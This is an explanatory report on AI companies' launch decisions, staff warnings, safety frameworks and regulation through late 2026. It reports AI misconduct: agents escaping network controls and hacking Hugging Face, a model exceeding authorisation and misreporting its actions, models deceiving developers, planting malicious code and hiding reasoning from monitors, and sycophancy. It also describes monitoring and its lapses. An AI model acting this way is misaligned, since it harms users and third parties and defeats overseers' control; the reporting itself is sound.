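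Before the launch, the company ran automated tests and safety checks, and offered the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Staff experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The experts did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

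OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it had seen that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The expert testers raised doubts before OpenAI decided to launch, but they gave few specifics. There is also no sign that OpenAI launched to meet a deadline. It had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so it had no public launch date to meet, although it may have had an internal schedule. The explanation that it trusted good data too much comes from OpenAI itself, and that mistake is less embarrassing to admit than rushing. Still, OpenAI also admitted that it had heard its testers' doubts and launched anyway, which it could have left out.

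Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to the people who had to decide. It said that odd behaviour is common during model development, that it can be hard to say what is wrong, and that relying on impressions feels risky when many other measurements look fine.

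OpenAI wrote that "some" testers felt something was off, but without knowing how many, outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed weak or strong evidence of a problem. As an invented example, suppose ten experts try every model, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a good model and a 50% chance of feeling uneasy about a bad one. If they judge independently, at least one will be uneasy about roughly 65% of the good models, so a company that stopped for every doubt would rarely launch anything. But three or more will be uneasy about only 7% of the good models and about 95% of the bad ones.

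OpenAI put too much trust in the user trial's good result, which was weak evidence against the experts' concerns. The company had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures it used in such trials. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the same facts as evidence that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is fair in the sense that the company launched it without a test it needed. But it doesn't follow that OpenAI was hurrying to meet a deadline, and another week of the existing tests would probably have produced more good scores.

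OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' hands-on checks and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. Previously, the checks that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so experts who disliked a model's manner had no such rule to cite. If OpenAI launched another model despite similar doubts, it would have to explain why the new rule did not apply.

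### GPT-5.2 and the request for more time

In December 2025 the dispute was about the release date. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November to wide praise. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. He put work on ChatGPT ahead of other projects, such as advertising.

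That Friday The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes the passage and gives the new date as 9 December. OpenAI did not reply to The Verge before publication. It launched the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

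Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.2 so that the company could improve the model, according to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. TechCrunch was repeating a claim from another source.

On launch day, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied to reporters that the company had rushed the release (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*). She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quoted her as saying that OpenAI had worked on the model "for many months".

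Simo's statements contradict The Verge's sources about why the model came out when it did. They don't settle whether OpenAI had once planned a later date, because a company can work on a model for many months and still bring its launch forward by two weeks.

OpenAI's executives said that early customers, including the legal start-up Harvey and the software company Notion, had been using the model for "several weeks", a claim that outsiders could in principle check. Kahn pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. The Verge's sources also described it as ready for release. This makes it less likely that the company launched an unfinished product. But these customers were trying the model on business tasks, and their weeks with it don't show how long safety testers had, or whether everyone used the same checkpoint.

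Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later played down the memo. He said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared a code red several times before, whenever it wanted staff to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal. If so, the memo is weak evidence of panic, but a routine push to meet a competitive goal can still put safety staff under pressure.

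No published evidence shows that the employees asked for more time on safety grounds, so this case can't be counted as a launch that overrode safety warnings. "More time to improve it" could mean improving the model's spreadsheets or reducing its factual errors, in which case the employees and their managers disagreed about quality. It could also mean making its answers safer for people in a mental health crisis. Simo said that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but some staff may still have wanted further improvement in those areas.

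Quality and safety are hard to separate in a chatbot that people confide in. In April, some experts worried about GPT-4o's tone and style, and what they had noticed turned out to be a safety problem. The wording of the December request would answer most of the question, but no one has published it.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to early 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers apart from adults. The company was therefore willing to miss an announced date, at least for a feature that mattered less in its competition with Google.

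### The 2026 emails and the Hugging Face breach

The strongest published evidence of an override comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026). Two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They feared the company could neither judge how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

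Reporters saw the employees' messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI took no extra security measures afterwards comes from the two workers, whom the newspaper did not name because they had no permission to speak publicly. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company either dismissed those concerns or acted on them too slowly. This part of the story is in 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the Times article.

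OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He said OpenAI kept improving its practices as models became more capable, but recognised that it needed to move faster. He also said it had slowed some development work to make research and testing more secure. 凤凰网 does not report him denying that the exchange took place. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI had announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, so its executives did not reject every warning.

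The word "ignored" in the headline is slightly misleading, since executives did answer the employees. Their answer is the most important evidence in the story because they gave the release date as their reason. The employees had identified a specific weakness months before anything went wrong. If the Times described the exchange accurately, the case meets all the conditions for a launch override.

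It is still an unusual example, because the employees complained about how OpenAI ran its tests rather than about a dangerous result. It is unclear whether they asked for a delay or just for better monitoring, which OpenAI might have been able to add without moving the launch date. The Times did not name the models, so readers can't match the warning to a particular launch.

#### From the warning to the breach

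In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to notice the trouble earlier. Its own account describes some of them, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describe others.

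| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The security leaders who handled the July problems did not know how significant this was | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop | The Next Web |
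| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | The security team closed one route and later rebuilt the service; testing resumed | OpenAI |
| 8–13 July | The main attack took place, with its peak from 11 July | The tests continued | Fortune |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI started an investigation and began stopping the tests | OpenAI |

The employees had complained about monitoring during tests, which matches an important part of what went wrong. The main attack began 11 days before an alert prompted OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its remedies also correspond to the employees' concerns. It has increased its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and CyberScoop listed tighter limits on network access and a 30-minute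 target for alerting staff among the changes.

But the emails don't show that the release date caused the breach. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so its tests can't have been rushed to meet its own launch date. Earlier models' release dates could have contributed indirectly if OpenAI kept its monitoring light to meet them and then tested the research model on the same systems. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

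A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the breach. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, one day after the main attack began. This is the closest connection between the breach and a launch, but the dates alone don't prove that anyone weakened the monitoring to meet the launch date.

It is also unclear whether the employees' proposals would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's monitoring picked up signs of trouble in May and June. The failure came afterwards, when the right people did not learn about the message board and the on-call staff let the test continue. More alerts might have changed little if staff had treated them the same way. A stricter system might have included a rule for when to stop a test, which could have ended the episode in June. Knowing exactly what the employees proposed would help show which is more likely.

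Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because companies with different managers and schedules had the same kind of accident, it is harder to blame the breach on one decision by OpenAI's executives. That doesn't excuse the decision, since the executives made it without knowing that their rivals would have trouble too.

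The emails are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's executives prioritized a release date over better monitoring, but much weaker evidence that this led to the attack. The lawsuits described earlier could make the full exchange public.

### Criticism that isn't tied to a launch

Many of the best-known warnings from AI companies' staff are not about a particular launch. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked to prevent far more advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation the day after it launched GPT-4o, according to the Washington Post story in the Sun Journal.

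Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Openai safety concerns agi*, a copy of an article from The Verge about the GPT-4o testing week, mentions the post. He complained about the company's priorities over several years and did not say that anyone had rejected a warning about GPT-4o, so the post does not show that he resigned in protest against that launch, even though the two events were close together.

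William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, left OpenAI in February 2024. That September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour, and that it might therefore miss dangerous abilities in future systems. His testimony, given under his own name, comes closer to the claim that release dates take priority over testing, but he described a pattern and did not identify who warned whom about which model.

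The two men's statements are evidence of how experienced safety staff saw the company. They make individual reports that the company overruled staff more believable, because such reports would fit what insiders had already described. But they can't substitute for those reports, because a company could neglect long-term safety research for years without ever refusing a tester more time.

Staff who feared legal trouble may have left out the details needed to show that a company overrode their warnings. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to criticise their employers over risks, including an end to agreements that forbid such criticism. In PBS's *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough*, a guest who had spoken to one of the signatories said they thought OpenAI was pushing out products too quickly. Platformer's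 *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the letter with earlier disputes at Meta and Google, where idealistic employees had also met obstacles and then gone public.

David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, which made him unusually well placed to know if the company overruled staff warnings. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he criticised its strategy of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable. His objection would apply even if OpenAI never rejected a request for more testing, since the strategy relies on finding some problems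 after release. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

A Reuters story that November described another long-running dispute, over OpenAI's security practices. Five people said some staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These concerns were about how the company protected itself and were not connected to a release date.

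Evidence of staff warnings may become harder to find. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, around the start of October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety committees that staff had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of their dismissal. This account counts in OpenAI's favour, especially because it comes from people in a dispute with the company. But they also worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are right, a drop in reported warnings would not mean that staff had fewer concerns. OpenAI denies punishing them for being outspoken and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

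### Fears about models that nobody has released

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some worried that the models were learning to get around safety rules when this earned them a higher score in training. Others said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them.

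Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

This is a prediction about launches that have not happened, so it isn't evidence that a company overrode staff warnings. The companies could still delay these models, restrict them or solve the problems first. Given the number of sources, the worry is probably real and fairly widespread, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show what share of staff agree with them.

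OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Both replies are easier to check than a general assurance because outsiders will eventually see whether releases slow down and which models come out.

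If a company releases one of these models, the Axios report will show that some staff had doubts beforehand. Showing that the company overrode a warning would still require a warning about that model and evidence that the launch date determined the decision to release it. Some insiders would prefer to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, which would remove the pressure of a public launch. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports that view, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible.

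## When companies held models back, and when they loosened their own rules

In 2026, OpenAI executives told worried employees that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. But the company also cancelled a planned launch that year because of the model's test results. On 28 September, the day before The New York Times published the employees' story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. No court or regulator appears to have ordered this, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral".

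### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra about four weeks earlier. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the next version was supposed to be much better at finishing tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the Journal did not name the evaluations. But Jain described two weaknesses that probably correspond to them. The model went beyond what its users had authorised without asking first, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

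These faults are more dangerous together. An agent repairing a program might delete a database it had no permission to touch. If it admits the deletion, the user can restore a backup that afternoon. If it reports only the successful repair, the user may not notice until the backups are gone too.

Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence was part of the model's appeal, but a model that keeps looking for another way when a tool fails may do the same when it lacks permission. OpenAI may therefore have found it hard to remove the fault without losing some of the improvement.

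News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Japan Today used the word "delaying", while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that the company would not release it. Both were partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but told the press that it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the launch would have been. Whether the wait made them safer depends on how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the two evaluations that its predecessor failed.

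Nobody has estimated what the decision cost OpenAI. The company announced it the day before DevDay, its annual developer conference, where it could have presented the model. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the October date seems to have been an internal plan, so OpenAI did not have to break a public promise. It also had other new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

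Only OpenAI could see the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders would probably have found it soon after a release. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

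The institute's report also makes the decision look less cautious. OpenAI held back a model for doing worse than its predecessor on two tests, but kept the predecessor on the market even though it had serious problems.

### Why OpenAI held it back

Outside pressure could explain the decision just as well as OpenAI's own standards do, because a launch that went wrong that autumn would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Another model had got into Australia's health data system, and the company had just disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Florida, which was already suing the company, asked for an injunction on the day of the cancellation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at the White House the next day for a meeting about AI.

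There is also a commercial explanation, but it is weak. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company that cannot serve its existing customers loses less by postponing a launch. However, the shortage did not stop OpenAI from releasing Sol and Luna later that month.

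Jackson expected cynics to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, since calling models dangerous makes them sound powerful. He pointed out that investors had begun to react badly to such warnings, which OpenAI must have noticed.

OpenAI's own rules gave it grounds to stop. After the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, the company had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It made that promise more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. But in August 2026 it also began to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, and it named the breach as one of the reasons. The decision was probably due both to the existing rule and to OpenAI applying its rules more strictly after the summer's incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have shelved the same model in June.

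### Pauses in training

A company can also slow down before it has a model to launch. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this part of post-training, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

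OpenAI gave two main reasons for the pause. One was the Hugging Face breach, which it could hardly have kept quiet because another company was the victim. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI reached that view internally on 7 August. The pause is therefore partly evidence that a company's own findings can slow its work, but OpenAI did not say how long it would have paused for Astra alone.

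The company wrote that its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only part it gave a figure for was monitoring the models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

Training stopped again in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that on 20 September an agent practising web searches exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

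OpenAI responded much faster than in July, when the main attack on Hugging Face ran for 11 days before the company began to stop the tests. But it seems to have been slower than its own August standard. For the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The pause may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Training was still halted, which left little time to correct the faults and repeat the tests before the end of October. With more time, the company might have tried to save the launch.

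Anthropic has said much less about the pre-training delay that its spokesperson mentioned to Mills. The company did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders can't estimate how much it set the company back or connect it to an incident. The spokesperson was also responding to a story about employees' fears, which gave the company a reason to mention the delay.

The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had recently become a publicly traded company and inventing a delay would have been a legal risk. But the delay does not show that testing can stop a launch, because Anthropic had no finished model to test at that stage. It was improving its security, not responding to a bad result from that model.

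### Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's open-weight model

Anthropic's strongest case of holding a model back came on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic said it didn't sell the model to everyone because the model's hacking ability had jumped. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence partly supported this. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

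The restriction lasted about nine weeks, during which Anthropic gave up sales of its best model to most of the customers who would have paid for it. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

More people could see the problem with Mythos Preview than with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the UK AI Security Institute tested it and the partners could try it on their own systems. Outside pressure is also a weaker explanation in this case, because Anthropic acted three months before the Hugging Face breach and before the US government forced it to withdraw two other models in June. The restriction may also have suited Anthropic because a large model is expensive to run and a scarce one attracts attention, but the hacking results alone would have been a good enough reason for it.

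Mythos Preview still differs from a cancelled launch, because the partners had the model from the first day and could use it on real software. Anthropic's tests changed who received the model and what they could do with it. For a danger like hacking, giving partners early access may be better than a delay, because defenders can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. It would not help with a model that deceives its users, because the partners would be users too.

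OpenAI's postponement of its open-weight model is the earliest of these cases. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. In July 2025, a few days before the planned release, Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. The company released it as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late.

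As part of its published tests for gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Staff fine-tuned versions of it for biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the High level in the company's framework. A few months earlier, Steven Adler had accused OpenAI of neglecting this sort of test.

OpenAI lost little by delaying, because the model was free to download. It had already missed a June release date for research reasons unrelated to safety, so it may have wanted to make other improvements in July as well. Outside pressure explains this decision less well than the later ones, because OpenAI had not yet had a serious breach and the Raine family did not sue until after the release. The best explanation is probably Altman's, that a company has more reason to test thoroughly when it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

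Only the open-weight model and GPT-6.1 Astra missed a planned launch date, and both delays lasted weeks. Both decisions had drawbacks, but neither required a company to give up a whole generation of models or fall a year behind its rivals.

### The clause about rivals

Companies were also rewriting their rules while they made these decisions. OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing times and one day before it launched o3. The table compares the new version with the one from 2023.

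| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI that speeds up AI research |
| Condition for release | A grade of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for any model that reaches High |
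| When tests happen | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Automated tests before every covered release; longer expert studies if the Safety Advisory Group wants them |
| Version tested | Fine-tuned for a particular misuse, without safeguards | One that almost never refuses; fine-tuned where users could do the same, for example with open weights |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on certain conditions |

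Some of these changes made the rules clearer or stricter. OpenAI now had to write a report on the safeguards for each model that needed them, and it added AI research to the list of dangers. Other changes gave OpenAI more freedom. Fortune (2025) reported that testing for persuasion and disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations.

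One change to OpenAI's rules was explicitly meant to speed up testing. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. The Financial Times' sources had attributed shorter testing to competition, while OpenAI presented faster testing as a sensible response to more frequent releases.

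The clause about rivals attracted the most criticism. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

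OpenAI argued that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. How much they can achieve depends partly on how many times an attacker can try the rival's model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rival's model blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 99%. An attacker who tries each model once has a 50.5% chance of getting help, if the two results are independent. If OpenAI's model blocks only 80%, still far more than the rival's, the chance rises to 60%. But an attacker who can try the rival's model 20 times will almost certainly succeed there, so OpenAI's safeguards make hardly any difference.

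The argument therefore depends on how easily attackers can use the other model. A model that anyone can download and query without limit comes close to the second situation, while one that requires a paid account, from a company that bans users for suspicious requests, is closer to the first. OpenAI would have to judge which situation it was in, and deciding it was in the second would save it money and please customers.

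Fortune reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The clause is worrying because if every company promised only to stay somewhat safer than its least careful rival, one reckless company could lower the standard for all. OpenAI anticipated this and wrote that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom". Under that condition, a company must stay safer than its least careful rival, but it can still weaken its safeguards as that rival weakens its own.

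The clause is narrower than some critics suggest. It concerns the strength of safeguards and does not allow OpenAI to skip tests or shorten a testing window. OpenAI has also promised to announce any change, so outsiders should learn if it ever uses the clause.

A less noticed passage may matter more in practice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. This is part of the ordinary review, and OpenAI's promise of a public announcement does not cover it. A rival's behaviour could therefore affect a launch decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

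### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version does not keep the 2023 promise to pause training or delay a launch if safeguards were not ready, at least not in its original form. It separates measures Anthropic will take regardless of what other companies do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still expects to delay development in some circumstances, depending partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

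Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It also thought that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help. In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

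Anthropic's argument resembles the one behind OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic's change affects a more important decision. Anthropic gave up a rule that could have stopped it from building or releasing a model, while OpenAI allowed itself to weaken safeguards on a model it was going to release anyway.

The argument is strongest for a long pause. If Anthropic had stopped training for two years, its rivals would probably have carried on. The cases above involved delays of only a few weeks, for which the argument is weaker. OpenAI did not lose its place among the leading companies by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, nor did Anthropic by restricting Mythos Preview. A rule requiring short delays for unfinished safeguards would have harmed a company's competitive position much less than the pause Anthropic had in mind.

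Making a delay depend on competition is also a problem because the condition is hardest to meet when a rival is close behind or ahead, which is when companies are most likely to rush. The old promise was valuable because it applied then too. Anthropic could answer that a promise it would eventually have broken was worth less than it seemed, and that admitting this was more honest.

OpenAI and Anthropic each held a model back within about three months of loosening their own rules. OpenAI added the clause about rivals in April 2025 and postponed its open-weight model three months later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and restricted Mythos Preview in April. A company can hold a model back without a rule that forces it to, but customers and governments can't rely on such a decision as they could on a rule, because they learn of it only afterwards.

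### OpenAI's stricter requirements in autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to tighten its rules. Its 2025 framework already required it to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level for hacking until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote only that GPT-6 Astra "may" have reached that level. It continued some of the training under its strictest security, paused the rest, and launched the model within a month of the 7 August finding.

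This possibly complied with the framework, because OpenAI described its evidence as preliminary. But whether the company had to stop or could continue with extra precautions depended on the word "may", and the company itself made that judgement. It also conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published training guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents are based on the "safety cases" used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to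 predict.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now goes through three stages, and both it and its safeguards must pass a safety review before it can move on. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection and can cut off its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Before employees use the model for real work, staff test whether it tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. They also replay records of earlier programming work to see how the model would have behaved. During internal use, the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts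 from the period of internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

The second stage is especially relevant to models like GPT-6.1 Astra, because staff may not notice a model exceeding its task or misreporting its work until it has a long job and real tools. OpenAI had already found unwanted behaviour in its long-running model this way. But internal use also exposes OpenAI's own systems to a model that has not finished its safety checks, so the company monitors all such use.

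OpenAI has said only that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The clearest sign that they might is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, although that happened before OpenAI published the November document. The requirements concern the evidence a model must produce and do not guarantee testers a minimum number of days. This could protect testers better than a minimum period would, because a model with unclear results would have to wait no matter how long the tests had already taken. Whether it does depends on who decides that the evidence is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership can still reject the group's advice.

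OpenAI keeps these rules apart from its legal duties. In May 2026 it published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote there that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The company can loosen those practices, as it did with some of its rules in April 2025.

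## What laws and governments now require

OpenAI broke no law when it loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, because no law yet required it to have such a framework. Since then, the European Union and several American states have adopted rules on testing or reporting, and the US government has intervened in individual launches.

An outside requirement is one that a company doesn't write, can't waive and can be penalised for breaking. Many of the new rules don't meet all three conditions. California, for example, can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but the company writes that framework.

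The table compares the main rules on four points that matter when a launch date is close.

| Rule | Must the company run tests? | Minimum time for testing | Must a report come out by launch? | Who can penalise a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those its own framework promises | None | Yes, in public | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
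| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those its own framework promises | None | Yes, in public | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Those its own framework promises | None | Yes, in public | State attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for the most capable models | None | No public report, but records for regulators | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
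| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, before launch | 20 business days, as an example | Yes, to regulators, who may allow a short delay | Nobody directly; the Commission enforces the Act behind it |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | None; government access lasts 30 days at most | No | Nobody |

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. An analysis for the State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. Most of its requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

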